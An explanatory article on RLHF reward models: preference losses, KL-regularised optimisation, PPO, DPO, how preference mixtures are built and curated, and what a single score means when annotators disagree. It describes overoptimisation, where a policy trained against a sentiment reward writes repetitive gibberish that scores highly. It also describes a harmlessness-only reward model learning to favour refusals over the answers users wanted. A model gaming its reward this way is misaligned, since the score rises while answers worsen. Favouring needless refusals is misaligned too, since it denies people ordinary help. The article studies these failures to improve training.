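# Reward models trained on mixed preference data: what they capture, how they are tested, and what happens when a language model is optimised against them

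## What is a reward model, and what does it do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. A higher number means people are more likely to prefer the answer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that get higher numbers.

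RLHF uses a reward model because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the language model tries, and a training run produces far more answers than anyone could pay people to read. Training the reward model on human comparisons also works for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. Most readers can tell which of two summaries is better, even if they could not write a very good one or program a definition of one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes the score as "proportional to (some aspects of) the quality" of a text, so the score may leave out other aspects. Developers also use reward models outside RLHF, for instance to filter training data.

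The method was first developed on tasks that did not involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. The agents had no access to the game's score. Feedback on less than 1% of their interactions was enough to train them, and they could learn new behaviours such as a backflip from about an hour of a person's time.

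*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from its RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate the references, 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%.

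Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to the range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. It introduced a set of models called InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of the smallest, which again had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT led to ChatGPT.

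### The pipeline, step by step

Developers start with a language model that can predict the next token (a word or part of one) in ordinary text. They fine-tune it on good answers written by people, and the result is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this fine-tuning.

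Next, the developers sample several answers to each prompt and ask annotators to compare them. A prompt with one chosen answer and one rejected answer is a preference pair. To save time, InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. AI judges can also supply the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, notes that AI labels cost much less but bring the judge's own biases into the data. Training sets are often preference mixtures, which combine pairs from several datasets, groups of annotators or labelling methods.

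The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, has been replaced with one that produces a single number. In LLaMA 7B, a small open model, the new layer takes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that make up the network's internal state at that point. Training then adjusts the whole network, so the reward model can draw on what the language model had already learned about text. It scores only finished answers. It can also be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters throughout, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

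In the last step the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers like the high-scoring ones. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this step had no human labels. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and repeat the reinforcement learning. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, though, came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore had to score many answers from a policy that had changed since the annotators made their comparisons.

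### From choices to scores

To train on comparisons, developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and serves wherever people rank things from pairwise contests. Write r(x, A) for the reward that the model gives to answer A on prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

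where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The analogy is exact up to a change of units, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training picks the network's weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

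loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(0.8), or 0.69. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the model had given that outcome a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Wider gaps make agreement cheaper and disagreement dearer:

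| Reward gap (A minus B) | Predicted probability that A wins | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The same formula sets the size of each correction, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the label. A label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.31, and a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.69, so one surprising label changes the gap more than twice as much as one expected label. If 69% of annotators choose A and 31% choose B, the corrections cancel and the gap settles at 0.8. The gap therefore reflects how often people choose A over B rather than how much better A is, an important difference when annotators disagree.

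The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes become extremely rare as the gap between the two rewards grows, but real annotators sometimes click the wrong button however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

### What a single score does not mean

Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss. Adding 5 to both scores in the example, making them 6.2 and 5.4, leaves the predicted probability at 0.69. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, since the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. In statistical terms, the data identify only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

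A score of 2.0 is therefore uninformative on its own. If a reward model gives 2.0 to a poem and 0.5 to an answer about tax law, we can't conclude that the poem is better, because the two were never compared in training. Comparing two policies by their average score on the same prompts is safer, because each prompt's offset applies to both policies and cancels out.

Developers usually fix a zero point for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' demonstrations. This moves every score by the same constant, so the offsets between prompts don't change.

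### Training a policy against the score

Training a policy only to maximise its expected score from a reward model can produce gibberish that scores highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, includes samples from a run of this kind, with an automatic sentiment score as the reward. The policy reached a mean score of about +8.0 with continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding a bonus for varied output still produced gibberish.

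Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the starting policy, the objective is to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers y sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. At 3 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 20 times as probable under that policy as under the starting one. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat.

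Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

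The ideal policy's probability for each answer is the starting policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that the starting policy would never write still has zero probability, however high its score. Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt to the scores multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the division cancels, so this ambiguity in the scores does not change the ideal policy.

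The value of β determines how strongly the reward changes the policy. In the earlier example, the two answers had rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. If the starting policy writes the lower-scoring answer ten times as often as the other, then with β = 1 the reward gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(0.8), about 2.2, and the lower-scoring answer is still about 4.5 times as common. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(8), nearly 3,000, and the higher-scoring answer becomes about 300 times as common as the other.

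A small β amplifies the effect of the reward model's errors as well as its accurate scores. If the model overrates an answer by 0.3, the error multiplies that answer's probability relative to other answers by 1.35 at β = 1 and by 20 at β = 0.1. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

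### PPO and best-of-N

Nobody can compute this ideal policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between sampling a batch of answers from the current policy and making several passes of updates on that batch. For each token it estimates an advantage, A, which is how much better the result was than expected. The expected result comes from a value function, another network that predicts the reward from the text so far. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less. It maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), as set out in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026),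 where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase this quantity further. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates.

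Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how far the policy moves. The KL penalty keeps it near the model it started from. Clipping limits only how far it moves from the version that generated the current batch, and that version changes with every batch, so with clipping alone the policy could still drift arbitrarily far from the starting model over a long run.

Best-of-N uses the reward model with no further training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The method works with almost any language model but requires N times as much writing for each answer. It is also gentler than a small β in one respect, because no single answer can become more than N times as probable as it was. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger N also makes the policy more likely to produce an answer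 that the reward model overrates.

### Verifiable rewards and direct preference optimisation

Some tasks do not need a learned reward because a program can check the output directly, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. These rewards are called verifiable, and they are often just 0 or 1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known product of such training. A learned reward is a noisy estimate of something nobody observes directly, whereas a verifiable reward is often close to noiseless. However, success on verifiable tasks may be so rare that the policy seldom gets any reward to learn from. Liu and colleagues regard the two kinds of reward as complements. A checker can confirm that a sum is right, but it cannot measure whether an explanation is helpful, tactful or safe, so developers still depend on preferences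 for those qualities.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the preferences and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the ideal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the score of one answer from the score of another. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

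loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)]).

The policy now serves as its own reward model. An answer's implicit score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability before this training. Developers minimise this loss on the preference pairs as they would for any classifier, without having the policy generate new answers. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

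Those are small models by present standards, and the comparison is not settled. Liu and colleagues read the later theory as favouring a separate reward model when preference data are scarce or the assumptions behind the loss may be wrong, and DPO when the policy is flexible enough to represent the preferences. A separate reward model can also score answers that no annotator has seen, which PPO and best-of-N both need. DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption and trains on the same pairs, so careless labels or a lopsided preference mixture also affect its policy.

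## What goes into a preference mixture, and how does its make-up change the reward model?

The Bradley–Terry loss treats every preference pair the same way, regardless of who chose the winning answer, what instructions they followed or how sure they were. Developers consider these factors before training, when they choose which pairs to include. Most combine several sources, because a dataset that is good for judging code may contain nothing about safety. The choice of sources strongly affects which answers the reward model scores highly.

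### Where the labels come from

The oldest way to collect preference data is to pay people to compare answers. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset comes from crowdworkers who chatted with a language model and chose between two answers at each turn. "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless", the two qualities they judged.

Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets do more than choose the better answer. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In HelpSteer3, which has about 40,000 pairs, annotators rate how much better one answer is on a scale from −3 to 3. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* that the people who labelled HelpSteer3's science and coding pairs had a relevant degree or had worked as software engineers.

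In the UltraFeedback dataset, an AI judge's ratings determine which answer is labelled as preferred. To see how far such labels differ from human ones, Driss and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to relabel 155,577 pairs that people had already judged. Its choice matched the person's 68% of the time. Two people would not always agree on these pairs either, so the other 32% are not all mistakes by the AI judge.

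Those pairs came from Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. Visitors choose their own prompts, so the data resemble ordinary use. But nobody trains the voters or checks their reasons, and some votes come from bots.

Developers can also build a pair so that they know the winner in advance. They might pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or ask a language model to write an answer with a deliberate flaw.

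Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, some already mixtures, and another on all of them combined. They tested every model on seven benchmarks that measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. One benchmark consists of votes from Arena.

| How the labels arise | Training data | Average over seven benchmarks | Agreement with Arena votes |
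|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part only | 44.8 | 41.9% |
| Rated attributes | HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5% |
| Graded preferences | HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5% |
| AI judge | UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 64.4% |
| User votes | Arena (100,000-vote release) | 61.7 | 69.4% |
| Constructed pairs | OffsetBias | 57.9 | 51.3% |
| All of the above and more | All datasets combined | 68.9 | 65.5% |

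Of the 39 datasets, Arena data produced the best predictor of Arena votes, but its average score is well below UltraFeedback's. A reward model trained on one group's choices mainly learns what that group likes. This is a problem if developers want it to judge something else, such as whether a proof is correct.

Combining everything brought almost no benefit. The full pool scored 68.9, while the best single entry, a mixture that the Allen Institute for AI made for its OLMo 2 models, scored 69.4. Liu, Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that simply adding more preference pairs does not work. The half-point drop is too small to mean much, because in another experiment they treated reward models up to 0.6 points apart as equally good. But the full pool was much larger than that one mixture and should have scored clearly higher.

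### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

The reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons agreed with Arena voters less often than chance. This is probably because a refusal is nearly always the more harmless answer, so the model learned to favour refusals and gave lower scores to the answers voters wanted.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who built HH-RLHF, found the same conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did worse than chance on the other. Training on both largely solved this, because the reward model could learn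 from the prompt whether to favour a useful answer or a polite refusal.

A year later, Meta instead trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. About a tenth of the safety model's training data still concerned helpfulness, which made that model more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe.

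Developers who use two reward models can write down when safety should take priority and change that rule without retraining either model. With a single reward model, the priority depends on how many pairs of each kind went into the mixture, and developers can only discover it by testing.

### Nemotron-Cascade's 82,000 pairs

Nemotron-Cascade is a family of reasoning models that NVIDIA released in December 2025. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, and the team generated the remaining 36,000 or so with language models. Each pair counts once in the loss, so each source's weight is its share of the pairs, about 12% for HelpSteer2 and 44% for each of the other two.

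The team removed about 4,000 pairs with a score of 0 from HelpSteer3 before adding it to the mixture. A score of 0 means the two answers are equally good, and the Bradley–Terry loss needs one to be preferred. The loss also doesn't use the size of the score, so a pair in which one answer is much better counts the same as a pair in which it is slightly better.

The team made the generated pairs with two versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open language model from China. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was the stronger model and the original DeepSeek-V3 was the weaker one.

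 The steps were as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites a prompt so that it is slightly off-topic. A question about pruning an apple tree might become one about planting an apple tree.
2. The stronger model answers the rewritten prompt. Its answer becomes the rejected one, because it does not address the original question.
3. The weaker model answers the original prompt, and its answer becomes the chosen one.

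Wang and colleagues found it essential to take the good answers from the weak model and the bad ones from the strong model, because otherwise the pairs are too easy to tell apart. If the better-written answer always wins, a reward model can get every pair right by rewarding fluent prose, without checking whether the answer fits the question. This shortcut fails when the better-written answer is the wrong one. The team also tried asking strong models to write subtly incorrect answers, but this did not work.

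Reversed pairs could introduce a bias of their own, because the preferred response always has the weaker model's style. The idea came from OffsetBias, and the table above shows that training on OffsetBias alone produces a poor reward model. Such pairs seem to work as a correction to a mixture that already contains ordinary comparisons. They can also inflate a reward model's test results, because Malik and colleagues write the wrong answers for one category of RewardBench 2 in much the same way.

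The mixture also limited which prompts could be used to train the policy. When Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, the scores became misleading and training was often unstable or collapsed. They therefore reused prompts from the preference mixture, leaving out mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answers more reliably. In an early run that kept the mathematics prompts, the policy's result on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell by 2%.

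### Sources, epochs and the base model

Adding a source helps most when it covers something the others lack. Malik and colleagues compared reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, on the Allen Institute's Tulu data and on both. The Skywork data helped with safety and with keeping answers focused on the question, while the Tulu data helped with factual accuracy. Training on both gave a higher average score than training on either alone. In mathematics, the base model (the language model that developers turn into a reward model) mattered more than the data.

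Other results show how much depends on the base model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained several base models on the same 26 million pairs. Among three of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 on their benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B 82.8 and Qwen3-8B 79.3. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap with their own mixture. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters scored 93.2 on the original RewardBench, while a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 46.4 in the mode that writes out its reasoning and 91.7 with that mode off. They suspect that Qwen3's earlier training focused too much on mathematics and code and too little on general preferences.

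Increasing the base model from 7 to 72 billion parameters also raised the RewardBench score from 92.0 to 95.2, and the larger models' scores depended less on an answer's style. Earlier training on other preferences made less difference. A 72-billion-parameter model already trained on about 15 million preference pairs learned faster at first, but its final score was 94.1, slightly below that of a model of the same size without that training.

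Developers also have to choose the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The usual advice is one, because a large network can memorise pairs it sees repeatedly. Wang and colleagues tried longer runs and got their best result with one epoch, but Malik and colleagues found that more than one can help. The two teams used different data and base models, so the best number may vary, and developers have reason to test it for each new mixture.

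### Curating 40 million pairs

Since pooling public datasets had helped so little, Liu, Zeng and colleagues looked for a way to remove the bad pairs. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs. The team kept 26 million and used them to train eight reward models.

They first removed duplicates and any pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark prompt. Removing these overlapping pairs, called decontamination, prevents a reward model from scoring well just because it was trained on the test prompts. A later check for shorter runs, down to five tokens, in both prompts and answers found no further contamination. Matching text this way can miss reworded test questions.

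The first stage of the curation combined human and AI labels. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Annotators then labelled some of the pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but the final decision had to be their own. The team repeated the following loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs that language models have labelled.
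2. Test it on the pairs that people have labelled.
3. For each pair it gets wrong, find up to eight similar pairs in the unlabelled pool. For a pair it gets right with probability p, find 8(1 − p), rounded up. A confident correct prediction with p = 0.9 brings in one new pair, and a hesitant one with p = 0.6 brings in four.
4. Have several language models label the new pairs, after showing them similar examples with human labels.

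The loop concentrates on cases where the reward model is weakest. It produced about a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. The paper itself gives only an upper limit of 500,000.

The second stage needed no more human labels. The team trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the tens of millions of remaining pairs. A pair was kept if its original label agreed with this model and also with either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges. When people checked a random sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of the reversals it would make.

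### Quantity against quality

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to test which parts of this process mattered. The table shows average benchmark scores at the start and after eight rounds of the first stage.

| How the team treated the new pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by AI judges and a reward model, without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
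| Filtering guided by human labels | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. But about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Human labels account for most of the gain, but only when the annotators had good support. In a separate test that started from a score of 71.0, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the AI-written descriptions, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. In many pairs, the right choice depends on a fact or a piece of code, and an annotator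 without tools may not know which answer is right.

Adding the reversed pairs to the 26 million raised an experimental reward model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, presumably because many of the original labels were wrong. However, Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not have the budget to examine the reversed pairs closely, and they warn that some may be noisy or may reflect preferences that few people share.

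Their procedure also favours questions with clear answers. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, followed written guidelines instead of their own taste, and discarded pairs they could not judge. Benchmark pairs also tend to have clear winners, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest may be one reason for the high scores. The results are therefore stronger evidence that curation helps with checkable questions than that it helps with matters of taste.

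The team did train policies with the new reward models. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning gave an average of 33.2 on four benchmarks of chat quality. Reinforcement learning with an older Skywork reward model of 8 billion parameters lowered this to 31.6, while the new one of the same size raised it to 40.9. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 40.2. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 40.0 after fine-tuning, 45.9 with the older reward model and 52.3 with the new one. The prompts for these runs came from the same pool as the new reward model's training data, which may have favoured it, given the trouble Wang and colleagues had with unfamiliar prompts.

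### Learning a weight for each pair

Filtering is all or nothing: a pair stays or goes. Driss and colleagues instead give each pair its own weight and learn the weights automatically. If ℓᵢ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on pair i, the reward model minimises

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ.

A weight of 0 removes a pair, and a weight of 2 makes it count double. Choosing the weights requires a small, trusted set of preference pairs, called the target set, from the area the developers care about. A good weight lowers the reward model's loss on the target set.

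The method works as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted pairs for a short stretch, typically 5–10% of a full run.
3. Measure its loss on the target set.
4. For each training pair, calculate how the target loss would have changed if that pair had counted slightly more. This quantity is called a metagradient.
5. Raise the weights of pairs that would have lowered the target loss, and reduce the weights of those that would have raised it, stopping at zero.
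6. Continue training with the new weights. At the end of a full run, reset the reward model, keep the weights and start again.

The fourth step is easiest to understand when the stretch is a single training step. Let gᵢ be the gradient of pair i's loss, let h be the gradient of the target loss after the step, and let α be the step size. Slightly increasing the pair's weight wᵢ changes the target loss at the rate −α(gᵢ · h). The weight goes up if the two gradients point in similar directions, because learning from pair i then also improves the reward model on the target set, and it goes down if they point in opposite directions. Driss and colleagues carried the calculation through many training steps and found that using only one step worked worse.

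Most of their experiments fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on Arena votes. In one, the target was a set of 6,796 science, mathematics and coding pairs that experts or answer checks had labelled. Training on all 155,577 votes without weights gave a loss of 0.663 on a separate test set from the same area, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. With weights, the loss fell to 0.557. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct choice (the geometric mean) rose from about 52% to 57%, a real improvement that still leaves it a weak judge of technical answers.

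The paper also reports a loss of 0.578 for the same votes and target, from a separate comparison with methods that score each pair's usefulness and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. The strongest of these methods, TRAK, reached 0.619. The relative improvement over unweighted training is around 15% in both experiments.

Keeping only a few pairs can also distort the data. The shorter answer won about 40% of the time in the full set of votes, but 81% of the time in the 10% of pairs that TracIn, another selection method, rated most useful. A reward model trained on that subset had a test loss of 1.739, far worse than guessing, possibly because it had learned to favour short answers.

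Driss and colleagues tested whether developers with a trusted set of pairs should simply train on it. For every number of science and coding pairs they tried, the best approach was to set aside 250 pairs for learning the weights and add the rest to the training data.

### Combining human and AI labels

Learned weights also changed the value of AI labels. Driss and colleagues used 45,000 pairs with human votes and 110,000 different pairs labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, roughly the balance a developer with a limited budget might have. The target was a set of Arena votes on difficult, specialised prompts.

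Without weights, training on the human votes alone gave the lowest test loss. The AI labels alone did poorly, and the mixture fell between the two, so adding 110,000 pairs to the human votes did not help. With weights, the AI labels alone came much closer to the human votes, and the mixture did best. The weights presumably favoured the AI labels that help predict human votes on such prompts. The test set had only 547 pairs, so small differences may not be reliable. In several runs the weights also began to overfit, with the loss still falling on the target set but no longer on the test set.

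The same approach protected the reward model from bad data. When the team mixed 10,000 pairs from suspected bots into the human votes, the suspected bots' weights fell during training, and performance recovered in almost all cases.

Calculating metagradients takes a lot of computation, so the team looked for ways to reuse the weights. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Another version of the method learns a formula with 4,609 parameters that computes a pair's weight from a numerical summary of its text. The formula learned on one set of votes also worked on a set more than three times as large, most of which had not been used to learn it.

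Driss and colleagues report no policy trained against these reward models. They measure test loss and how well the reward models rank language models, so their results don't show whether a policy trained with a weighted reward model would write better answers. All seven authors list an affiliation with Arena, which supplied the votes, or with a company called Hiddenweights, and some are also affiliated with UCLA, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon.

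## What does one score mean when the people behind the data disagree?

Filtering and weighting can remove careless labels from a preference mixture, but careful annotators still disagree, for example about whether an answer should be short or include every caveat. The reward model still gives each answer a single score, because its input contains only the prompt and the answer, with no information about the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the labelling rule, which varies when comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness go into the same training set.

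### Two groups, one score

Suppose that 60% of annotators value answer A above answer B by 2 units, and the other 40% value B above A by 6. Within each group, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The larger group chooses A with probability σ(2), or 0.88, and the smaller group with probability σ(−6), or 0.002. If all the labels go into one pool, the probability that a label favours A is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.53.

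The reward model fits this with a gap of about 0.12 in favour of A, since σ(0.12) = 0.53. The average of people's utilities points the other way:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2.

On average, then, B is better by 1.2 units.

The smaller group cares three times as much, but this hardly affects the labels because its members already choose B almost every time, and each choice counts once however much the person cares. If they preferred B by 60 units instead of 6, the fitted gap would fall only from 0.118 to 0.114. A gap of 0.12 could also come from a population in which everyone is almost indifferent, or from one split 53% to 47% between people with strong, opposite preferences. In all these cases, no single score can predict more than 53% of the choices between A and B.

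A small β can turn this narrow lead into a large one. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often, a score gap of 0.12 with β = 0.02 makes A about 400 times as common as B, so the 40% who wanted B almost never get it.

The claim that B is better on average assumes that a unit of utility means the same in both groups. Someone with a gap of 6 picks B about 998 times in 1,000, but we can't tell from the choices alone whether the choice matters a great deal to them or they are decisive about small differences. If a unit in the smaller group is worth less than half a unit in the larger one, the average favours A.

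### Borda count

With only two answers, the pooled reward favours whichever one wins more of the comparisons. With three or more, the result is less obvious. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards rank the answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. In a Borda election with n candidates, each voter gives n − 1 points to their first choice, n − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0. Up to a change of scale, a candidate's total is the average probability of winning a comparison with another candidate:

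BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

By the theorem, the fitted reward of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). This assumes a finite set of alternatives, unlimited data, and comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. The model must also be flexible enough to give every alternative any score, and a small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best fit exists. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each alternative matches its actual number of wins, apart from a small correction for the penalty. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the ranking by score must match the ranking by wins.

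For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

A beats each of the others head to head, so voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner. The Bradley–Terry fit nevertheless ranks B first, and predicts that 58% of people choose B over A when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting theory in machine learning, lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count. It is debatable whether this is a failure here, because nobody ranks B last and B may be the better compromise.

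Without C in the data, A would have had the higher score. The fitted order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the annotators compared, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove this dependence. Developers determine which answers are compared when they pick the models that write them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% in the example pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win. They would have to coordinate and guess how the others vote, which is easier to imagine on a public voting site than among paid annotators.

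The theorem describes a real reward model only approximately, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the pairs are not a uniform sample, and a neural network has to generalise to new prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's argument that the voting analogy has limits. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an almost endless variety of answers, and the model changes while developers collect the data.

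### What the average would need

Siththaranjan and colleagues also compared Borda count with average utility. Borda count effectively replaces each person's utility for an answer with the share of alternatives that person likes less, then averages these shares across people. Very strong feelings therefore count for less than in an average of utilities.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the others, the information could decide whether they can afford to go. Including it would give higher average utility, but the pooled reward favours leaving it out. In other cases the percentile rule is a safeguard, because a policy that followed the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

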